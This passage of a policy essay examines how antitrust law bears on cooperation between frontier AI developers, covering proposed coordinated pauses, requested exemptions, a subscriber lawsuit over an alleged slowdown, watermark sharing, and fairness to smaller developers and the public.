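Congress extended similar protection to standards organisations in 2004 with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. To qualify, an organisation must have an open process with a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders control it. The Act protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages for any antitrust violations they committed there.

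The most useful model for sharing warnings is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators for security purposes without violating antitrust law. It might cover a jailbreak that helps someone break into a network, but it probably doesn't cover one that produces advice about a pathogen. Felstead recommends an express exemption for AI. Such protection can be fragile, since Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in late 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods.

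Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. In July 2020 the department cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments. Letters normally take much longer, and they don't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

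Acting on a government's orders is safer, and Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to pause. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't give companies the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and supported their scheme to raise petrol prices. By the same reasoning, President Trump's signature on the White House accord wouldn't protect the six companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

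Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which includes some civil emergencies. Officials attend the meetings, and companies that keep to the terms get a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The power could presumably cover some AI risks, but only if the administration chose to use it that way.

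A new statute could give developers more certainty than any of these, but an American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission. A joint delay by companies that sell in Europe would still have to satisfy Article 101.

### The agencies' inquiry

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones", such as one for collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines, arguing that they were outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

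In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into replacing their guidelines. Felstead reported in June that several respondents had asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI developers. He wants the new guidelines to explain when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason. As of early December, the agencies don't appear to have published new guidelines.

Restoring the old text wouldn't do much for frontier developers. The members of the Frontier Model Forum almost certainly have more than 20% of the market between them, which is over the limit for the first zone. The second zone, for joint research, required at least three comparable independent efforts outside the collaboration, and these might be hard to find if all the leading American developers joined. New guidelines could include examples, such as an exchange of information about jailbreaks the agencies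 would approve of and one they would challenge. They would still only describe how the agencies read the law, and a judge could read it differently.

### How much of the law has to change

Researchers disagree about whether developers need new rules or better legal advice. Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, examined 14 forms of cooperation under EU law and concluded that none should raise serious concerns if companies structure it carefully. They worry most that uncertainty about the law will discourage companies from cooperating.

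Felstead covers American law and is less confident that careful drafting is enough. In his 2025 paper he separates four concerns: limits on output, price fixing, market division and the exchange of sensitive information. In his March article in Lawfare he proposes remedies for cooperation in general. In his June article he focuses on the pause, and thinks a company's lawyers may have good reason to advise against taking part in it.

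The two analyses differ partly because the laws do. Article 101(3) expressly allows companies to cite technical progress in defence of an agreement, whereas *Professional Engineers* rules out the most natural argument for a pause. The analyses also consider different plans. Hua and Belfield wrote two years before Alaga and Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, and much of their list is milder measures such as information exchange and standards.

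The closest example to a pause is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it instead. Both analyses treat this promise as a potential problem under competition law. Felstead explains that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it can't assist a rival without the rival's consent, and if the two agree on terms, a court might find that they have agreed to restrict output.

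Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Hua and Belfield, like Miller, seem to be right about most of the cooperation that developers have tried so far. Felstead has the better argument about a joint pause, which careful drafting would not make legally safe under current American law.

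### The request for an exemption

AI companies have asked for clearer rules for some time. According to Felstead, Anthropic urged US regulators in 2024 to issue guidance on which safety coordination was allowed. Amodei went further in his September essay, asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

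Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). It hadn't become law when the companies' critics went to court in September.

On 15 September, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. Ferguson didn't name Anthropic and stressed that this was his personal opinion.

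His argument fits some proposals better than others. If a proposal combined a costly licence with permission to coordinate releases, each measure would protect the leading developers from competition. A waiver that covered only discussions of dangerous capabilities, and excluded prices and release dates, would give them much less to exploit.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators. "Moat" is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors. Law360 described the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had called his waiver narrow. Without a published draft, it is hard to tell how much the companies are asking for.

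Some Republicans in Congress, like the administration, are unreceptive to the request for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under one. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the other side of politics, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they support suitably structured safety talks.

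### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes Grok. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, in breach of section 1. They seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

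The plaintiffs argue that these four companies made their agreement in public, although companies usually try to hide a cartel. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) summarises their account, in which Amodei's essay was the offer. About an hour later, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also cite the July open letter, a working group that they say had met regularly since then, and OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

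According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption shows intent. Neither inference is strong. A cautious company might ask for permission even if it thought its plan was lawful, and a court that punished it for asking would discourage others from doing so.

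Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint". They have no objection to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept the companies' right to ask for regulation or an exemption. They also don't claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because subscription prices didn't rise. They say subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement makes the same price a worse deal. If full competition would have made a $20 subscription worth $2 a month more, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million over six months, and the companies would owe triple that, or $360 million, in damages. But calculating the actual loss would require estimating how good the models would have been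 without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs concede that the agreement was too recent to have affected any product.

Proving an agreement may be harder still. Three executives endorsed a general idea, but Altman's only specific commitment was to let in outside evaluators, not to slow down. Courts have been wary of similar claims. Passengers accused Delta and AirTran of using calls with investors to coordinate a fee for checked bags. In 2018 an appeals court ruled for the airlines because the evidence was equally consistent with their having acted independently.

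The working group could be more of a problem for the companies. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to Stan. But if the judge lets the case proceed, they can demand emails and notes. Any messages in which rivals discussed release dates would be far stronger evidence than social media posts. The plaintiffs may also point to the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed, though each company gave its own reasons.

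Levine reports that by 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court has scheduled its first case conference for 23 December. At the time of Levine's report, no judge had ruled on whether the case could proceed or whether the plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

### What antitrust experts recommend

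On 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum in *AI & Antitrust*. It had asked them how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. Almost none wanted Congress to create an exemption. The most common view was that existing law could handle such agreements but that guidance from the agencies would help.

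The experts gave different reasons. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, because developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. A third said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, but wanted the agencies to answer requests for review letters promptly. A fourth cited *Professional Engineers* and warned that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social goals too. That expert favoured guidance because the agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

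The Chamber quoted the experts anonymously and didn't report how many replied, so this is more a collection of informed opinions than a measurement of expert opinion. Still, the reluctance to grant an exemption is notable because the Chamber represents businesses.

### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

Some critics suspect that antitrust law gives AI companies an excuse. A company that doesn't want to share a warning or open its models to a rival can say its lawyers advised against it, and a company that wants fewer competitors can ask for an antitrust exemption in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao hold a version of this view.

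The companies' behaviour gives some support to the view that competition law isn't the main obstacle to cooperation on safety. They have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025, tested one another's models and written standards for content credentials, all without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief said that the talks about a standards body didn't need a waiver either. When the companies abandoned their second round of cross-testing, nobody reported antitrust as the reason. Developers haven't announced any request for a business review letter, which would be an obvious step for a company held back mainly by legal uncertainty.

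But the fear has some basis. Amodei's essay led to a lawsuit within a week, and even a weak claim can cost a company millions of dollars in legal fees and expose its internal messages. Felstead argues that this prospect deters companies whether or not they would win. Enforcement can also be political. In 2019 the first Trump administration investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the matter five months later.

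Whether a company's fear of antitrust law is reasonable therefore depends on what it wants to do. A developer's claim that the law stops it from sharing a jailbreak with competitors deserves scepticism, but lawyers who advise it against signing a contract with competitors to delay its next model are probably right.

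## When cooperation is fair to those outside it

Cooperation can be lawful but unfair to people outside it. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum share a jailbreak only among themselves, competition authorities probably won't object, but a seventh developer's customers stay exposed to an attack that the members know how to stop. Competition law mostly protects buyers. It doesn't settle whether a company owes its rivals a safety method, or who should decide how much risk the public runs.

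### Whether a company may keep a safety method to itself

In 1958 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a seat belt that held both the chest and the hips and that drivers could fasten with one hand. Volvo began fitting it as standard the next year and, according to the company's own history, immediately made the patent available to all car makers. It didn't charge royalties (Hagerty, *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*). Volvo calculates that the belt has saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

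Volvo's sharing of its three-point seat belt supports the idea of a duty to share. Volvo could prevent deaths in other companies' cars at little cost, and few people would say that a driver deserved a worse belt for having bought a different car. The example is weaker evidence that companies will give away something valuable. Another three-point belt already existed, and the Swedish patent authority wasn't sure that Volvo's was new, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. Many buyers disliked belts at first, so royalties might have been small. Sharing the belt also made Volvo known for safety, which presumably helped it sell cars.

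The usual objection to a duty to share safety research is that companies would do less of it if they had to give the results away. Suppose a method costs $5 million to develop and would earn the company $8 million in extra sales if kept secret, but only $2 million in goodwill if shared. A company that had to share it for free would expect to lose $3 million and wouldn't develop it. But if five rivals each paid $1 million for the method, the company would earn $7 million, including the goodwill, and make a $2 million profit. The objection therefore justifies charging a reasonable fee but not refusing to share.

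AI developers have faced a similar decision over text watermarks. When a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally determines which word it picks. A watermarking system replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the pattern it produces.

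Google DeepMind published its text watermarking method, SynthID-Text, in October 2024 and released the code so that other developers could use it with their own keys (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). OpenAI had also built a working watermark but didn't release it. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI gave other reasons, including concern that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI because English isn't their first language (TechSpot).

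Publishing the method wasn't enough to get rivals to use it. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude 22 months later, and *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) says this was to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI announced its own text watermark in October 2026, also because of the Act, and plans to release the technology as open source (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The law removed most of the disadvantage that OpenAI's users had warned about, because rivals in Europe had to mark their text too.

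DeepMind has become less open since then. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research to protect its lead (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). The restrictions may have hurt its recruitment. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. The analysts who compiled the figures suspect the publication rules played a part, but other developers were also recruiting hard at the time.

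A company's duty to share a method is strongest when the method protects strangers and reveals little about how to build a better product, as with a watermark. If a method also improves the product, as better instruction-following does, the company could fairly keep it to itself for a while or charge more for it.

### Who may decide about risks to the public

A patient in Lagos could die because criminals used an American AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. That patient has no vote in American elections or at the company that built the model. When a few developers agree on how safe a model must be, they also decide how much danger people like this patient will face. Individual consent is impossible because nobody can opt out of a catastrophe, so the nearest substitute is for these people to be represented in the decision.

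Developers can answer that they already make these decisions individually without consulting the public, and that waiting for a competent public body could leave everyone with no common rules. Brookings accepts part of this argument. It wants the people who know most about AI to help set the standards, but in a supervised process that includes civil society and is followed by audits and penalties. One of its models is the industry-led body that writes rules to prevent blackouts in North America under the oversight of a federal energy regulator.

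The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content offers some evidence that a public body can organise such a process fairly quickly. Hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society had until 23 January 2026 to send written comments, which the second draft took into account. The European Commission (2026) then invited more comments by 30 March. It published the final code on 31 July, two days before the rules took effect, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. But the authorities that must enforce the rules are still building their capacity. The claim that no public body can act is therefore too strong for writing rules, though it is closer to the truth for checking that companies follow them.

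Customers can't replace voters here, partly because they will have few companies to choose from. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and serving each additional customer is cheap. They conclude that governments may need to regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety as well as price.

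Companies don't need the public's permission to take more care, but they have a much weaker claim to decide together that a risk is small enough. Suppose six developers agree that each may run a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If they all run that risk for ten years, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 6%, which the public might never have accepted. Such an agreement can also lead a government to believe it needn't do more. Until a public body can set the limit, developers could give outsiders votes on it, publish the reasoning behind it and let it expire after a year or two.

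### What rules cost small and foreign developers

Safety rules add to the fixed costs that already favour large developers. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The study behind the proposal estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The higher setup cost would be 3.3% of a year's revenue for a firm with sales of €10 million, but only 0.003% for one with sales of €10 billion.

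The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, calculated from these figures that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. The researchers who made the original estimates objected that such calculations assumed a firm with none of the required procedures in place. All these numbers are forecasts made before the law took effect, and they concern high-risk products such as hiring software. Neither SAFA's founders nor the signatories of the White House accord have published comparable estimates for their own plans, although smaller developers need them to judge whether they could afford to take part.

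The marking code shows that a common rule needn't keep small firms out. About half of its roughly 190 signatories are small or recently founded, according to The Next Web. The part for companies that provide AI systems has 82 signatories and the part for organisations that publish AI content has 152, so about 44 signed both. But a signature doesn't show that a firm can easily pay for compliance, and firms that found the code too expensive probably didn't sign. Cost alone doesn't exempt a provider from the marking rules, although authorities may consider it when they decide what is proportionate (Faegre Drinker (2026)). Under the AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small firm with €10 million in sales could therefore be fined at most €300,000.

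Shared methods also reduce the burden. A start-up can now use SynthID-Text instead of paying researchers to invent a watermark. When large companies write a rule, it seems fair to expect them to release the tools others need to follow it.

Developers of open-weight models can't ensure that their models' text is watermarked, however much they spend. A text watermark is added as the software picks each word, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch that step off. A rule that held developers responsible for every copy would amount to a ban on releasing capable open-weight models, while exempting them would let people who want unmarked text get it from those models. For watermarks, the exemption is probably the better choice, because the harm from unmarked text is usually modest. An exemption from safeguards against biological weapons would be harder to defend, since the harm to victims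 is the same even if the model came from a small company or a free download.

Vipra and Korinek raise the possibility that having fewer competitors could make AI safer because the remaining ones would feel less pressure to hurry. They also warn that concentration can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. A developer that benefits from having fewer rivals has a conflict of interest in judging whether the public benefits too, so the companies already cooperating shouldn't be the ones to decide whether to exclude others.

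### Safety work that also pays

Some work that companies describe as safety research mainly improves their products. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) defined the title term as presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, and they found a way to measure how easily this could happen. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. For each safety benchmark, they checked how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 100%, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

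Two common measures of alignment, which reflect how much people or AI judges like a model's answers, had correlations of 79% and 62% with capability among chat models. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore score better on these alignment measures just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. If rivals pool money for safety research, outsiders could ask them for the same figure.

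A benchmark may be relevant to safety even if the correlation is high. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, which helps a hospital. The same model may also be more useful to a criminal, and the benchmark wouldn't measure that.

Companies can also use safety arguments to influence the rules they will have to follow. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, in which companies direct officials' attention to some problems and away from others, and 13 named direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about companies' influence over academic research. The interviews identify the kinds of influence that worry experts but can't measure how much that influence changed any law.

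The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was wary of an antitrust exemption partly because he doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But sincerity is hard to observe and may not matter much. Volvo's gift improved its reputation, but that didn't make drivers of other cars any less safe. Blocking accounts that copy a model likewise protects both the developer's sales and public safety.

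A commercial motive can make cooperation last longer, because it gives a company a reason to continue after public attention moves on. Knowing the motive also helps outsiders predict where cooperation will stop, probably at harms that don't affect sales. They can use a company's motives to decide which of its promises most need checking, but they should judge the arrangement by its effects.

### What companies may keep secret

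OpenAI tells the public how its text watermark works in outline but lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use the detector. It has good reason to be cautious. In its own tests on psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages of roughly 150 words, with a target of 1% false alarms. If a teacher checked 1,000 short answers, 100 of them written by ChatGPT, the detector would flag 80 of those and 9 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. About one in ten of the flagged answers would therefore be a student's own work. Rijo reports that detection drops to 17% if someone changes a quarter of the words. The teacher would then catch only 17 of the ChatGPT answers and still wrongly flag 9 others. A public detector would also let cheats keep editing until the watermark was no longer detected.

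The same figures are a reason to let outsiders test the detector, because an accused student can't independently check the error rate OpenAI reports. Google, by contrast, opened its detector for AI-generated content to the public in October (ICTjournal, *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA*, 2026). Anthropic promised a detection service, but in late November most people still couldn't test for Claude's watermark (Stellman, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, 2026). A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, keep only the key secret and let independent researchers measure the errors.

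Confidentiality between rivals is more troubling when it hides a fault from the people whom the fault endangers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, relaying the Financial Times report, describes cases in which DeepMind blocked papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics. If DeepMind warned the other companies privately, their customers may have been safer as a result. But customers who never learn of a fault can't choose a better product, and the company responsible has less reason to fix it.

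Software security has a better practice. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The Forum's members could apply a similar limit to the warnings they exchange. For a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, they could publish that the flaw existed, which models it affected and how long the fix took, but keep the prompts secret permanently.

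### Working with a reckless rival

A careful developer also has to decide whether to cooperate with a rival that neglects safety. Cooperating may help the rival look responsible, but refusing means losing any influence over it and leaving its customers less protected. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

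By these measures, sending a jailbreak warning to a reckless rival is easy to defend. It protects the rival's customers and contributes little to its recklessness, although the rival may spend less on its own testing if others do it. A joint safety label or public statement is much harder to defend, because it gives the rival a reputation it hasn't earned. In the chemical industry's early program, companies with poor records could hide behind the good name of the others.

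Developers could therefore give warnings to almost anyone but require proof of good conduct before they share a label. They should also decide in advance what would make them leave. Suppose a rival joins with a promise to test every new model for four weeks, then releases three models within a year without those tests. The partnership has failed to restrain it, and partners who stay and keep quiet are helping to excuse it. Leaving would protect their own reputations, and explaining publicly why they left would also warn customers.

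### Five tests of an arrangement

Outsiders can ask five questions about any form of cooperation: whether the gain in safety depends on it, who can join, what the members publish, who outside the group can check on it, and what happens when a member breaks the rules. The answers matter more when an arrangement is more restrictive. Companies can fairly exchange jailbreaks without publishing them, but a joint decision to withhold products from the public should have good answers to all five questions.

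The EU's marking code seems fair to those outside it. According to Law360, AI companies have sought a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together, and it is doubtful whether that would be fair to outsiders.

| Test | Marking code | Broad exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safety gain depend on cooperation? | Largely, since a developer that marks its text alone may lose users | Yes for a binding joint delay, no for most safety work |
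| Who can join? | Firms of any size; about half the signatories are small or new | Not specified |
| What do members publish? | The code and some methods, but not the keys | No public draft so far |
| Who outside can check? | Public authorities, still building capacity, and some researchers | Nobody, unless the exemption requires it |
| What happens on breach? | Fines under the AI Act | Not specified, and customers could lose the right to sue |

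The code is weakest on outside checking. Until the authorities can test the marks themselves, they will depend heavily on figures from the companies. A company that has to obey the underlying law anyway also gives up little by signing, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of their goodwill.

The exemption does badly mainly because its terms are unknown, and a narrower version could do better. It could cover only delays that follow a failed safety test, admit any developer that accepts the same tests, and end automatically after six months unless a public authority renewed it. The last row of the table would still need the most attention. Customers who suspect that developers are colluding can now sue them, as four subscribers did in September. A law that removed that right would have to replace it with something at least as strong, such as a regulator that could inspect the companies'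 records and end the delay.
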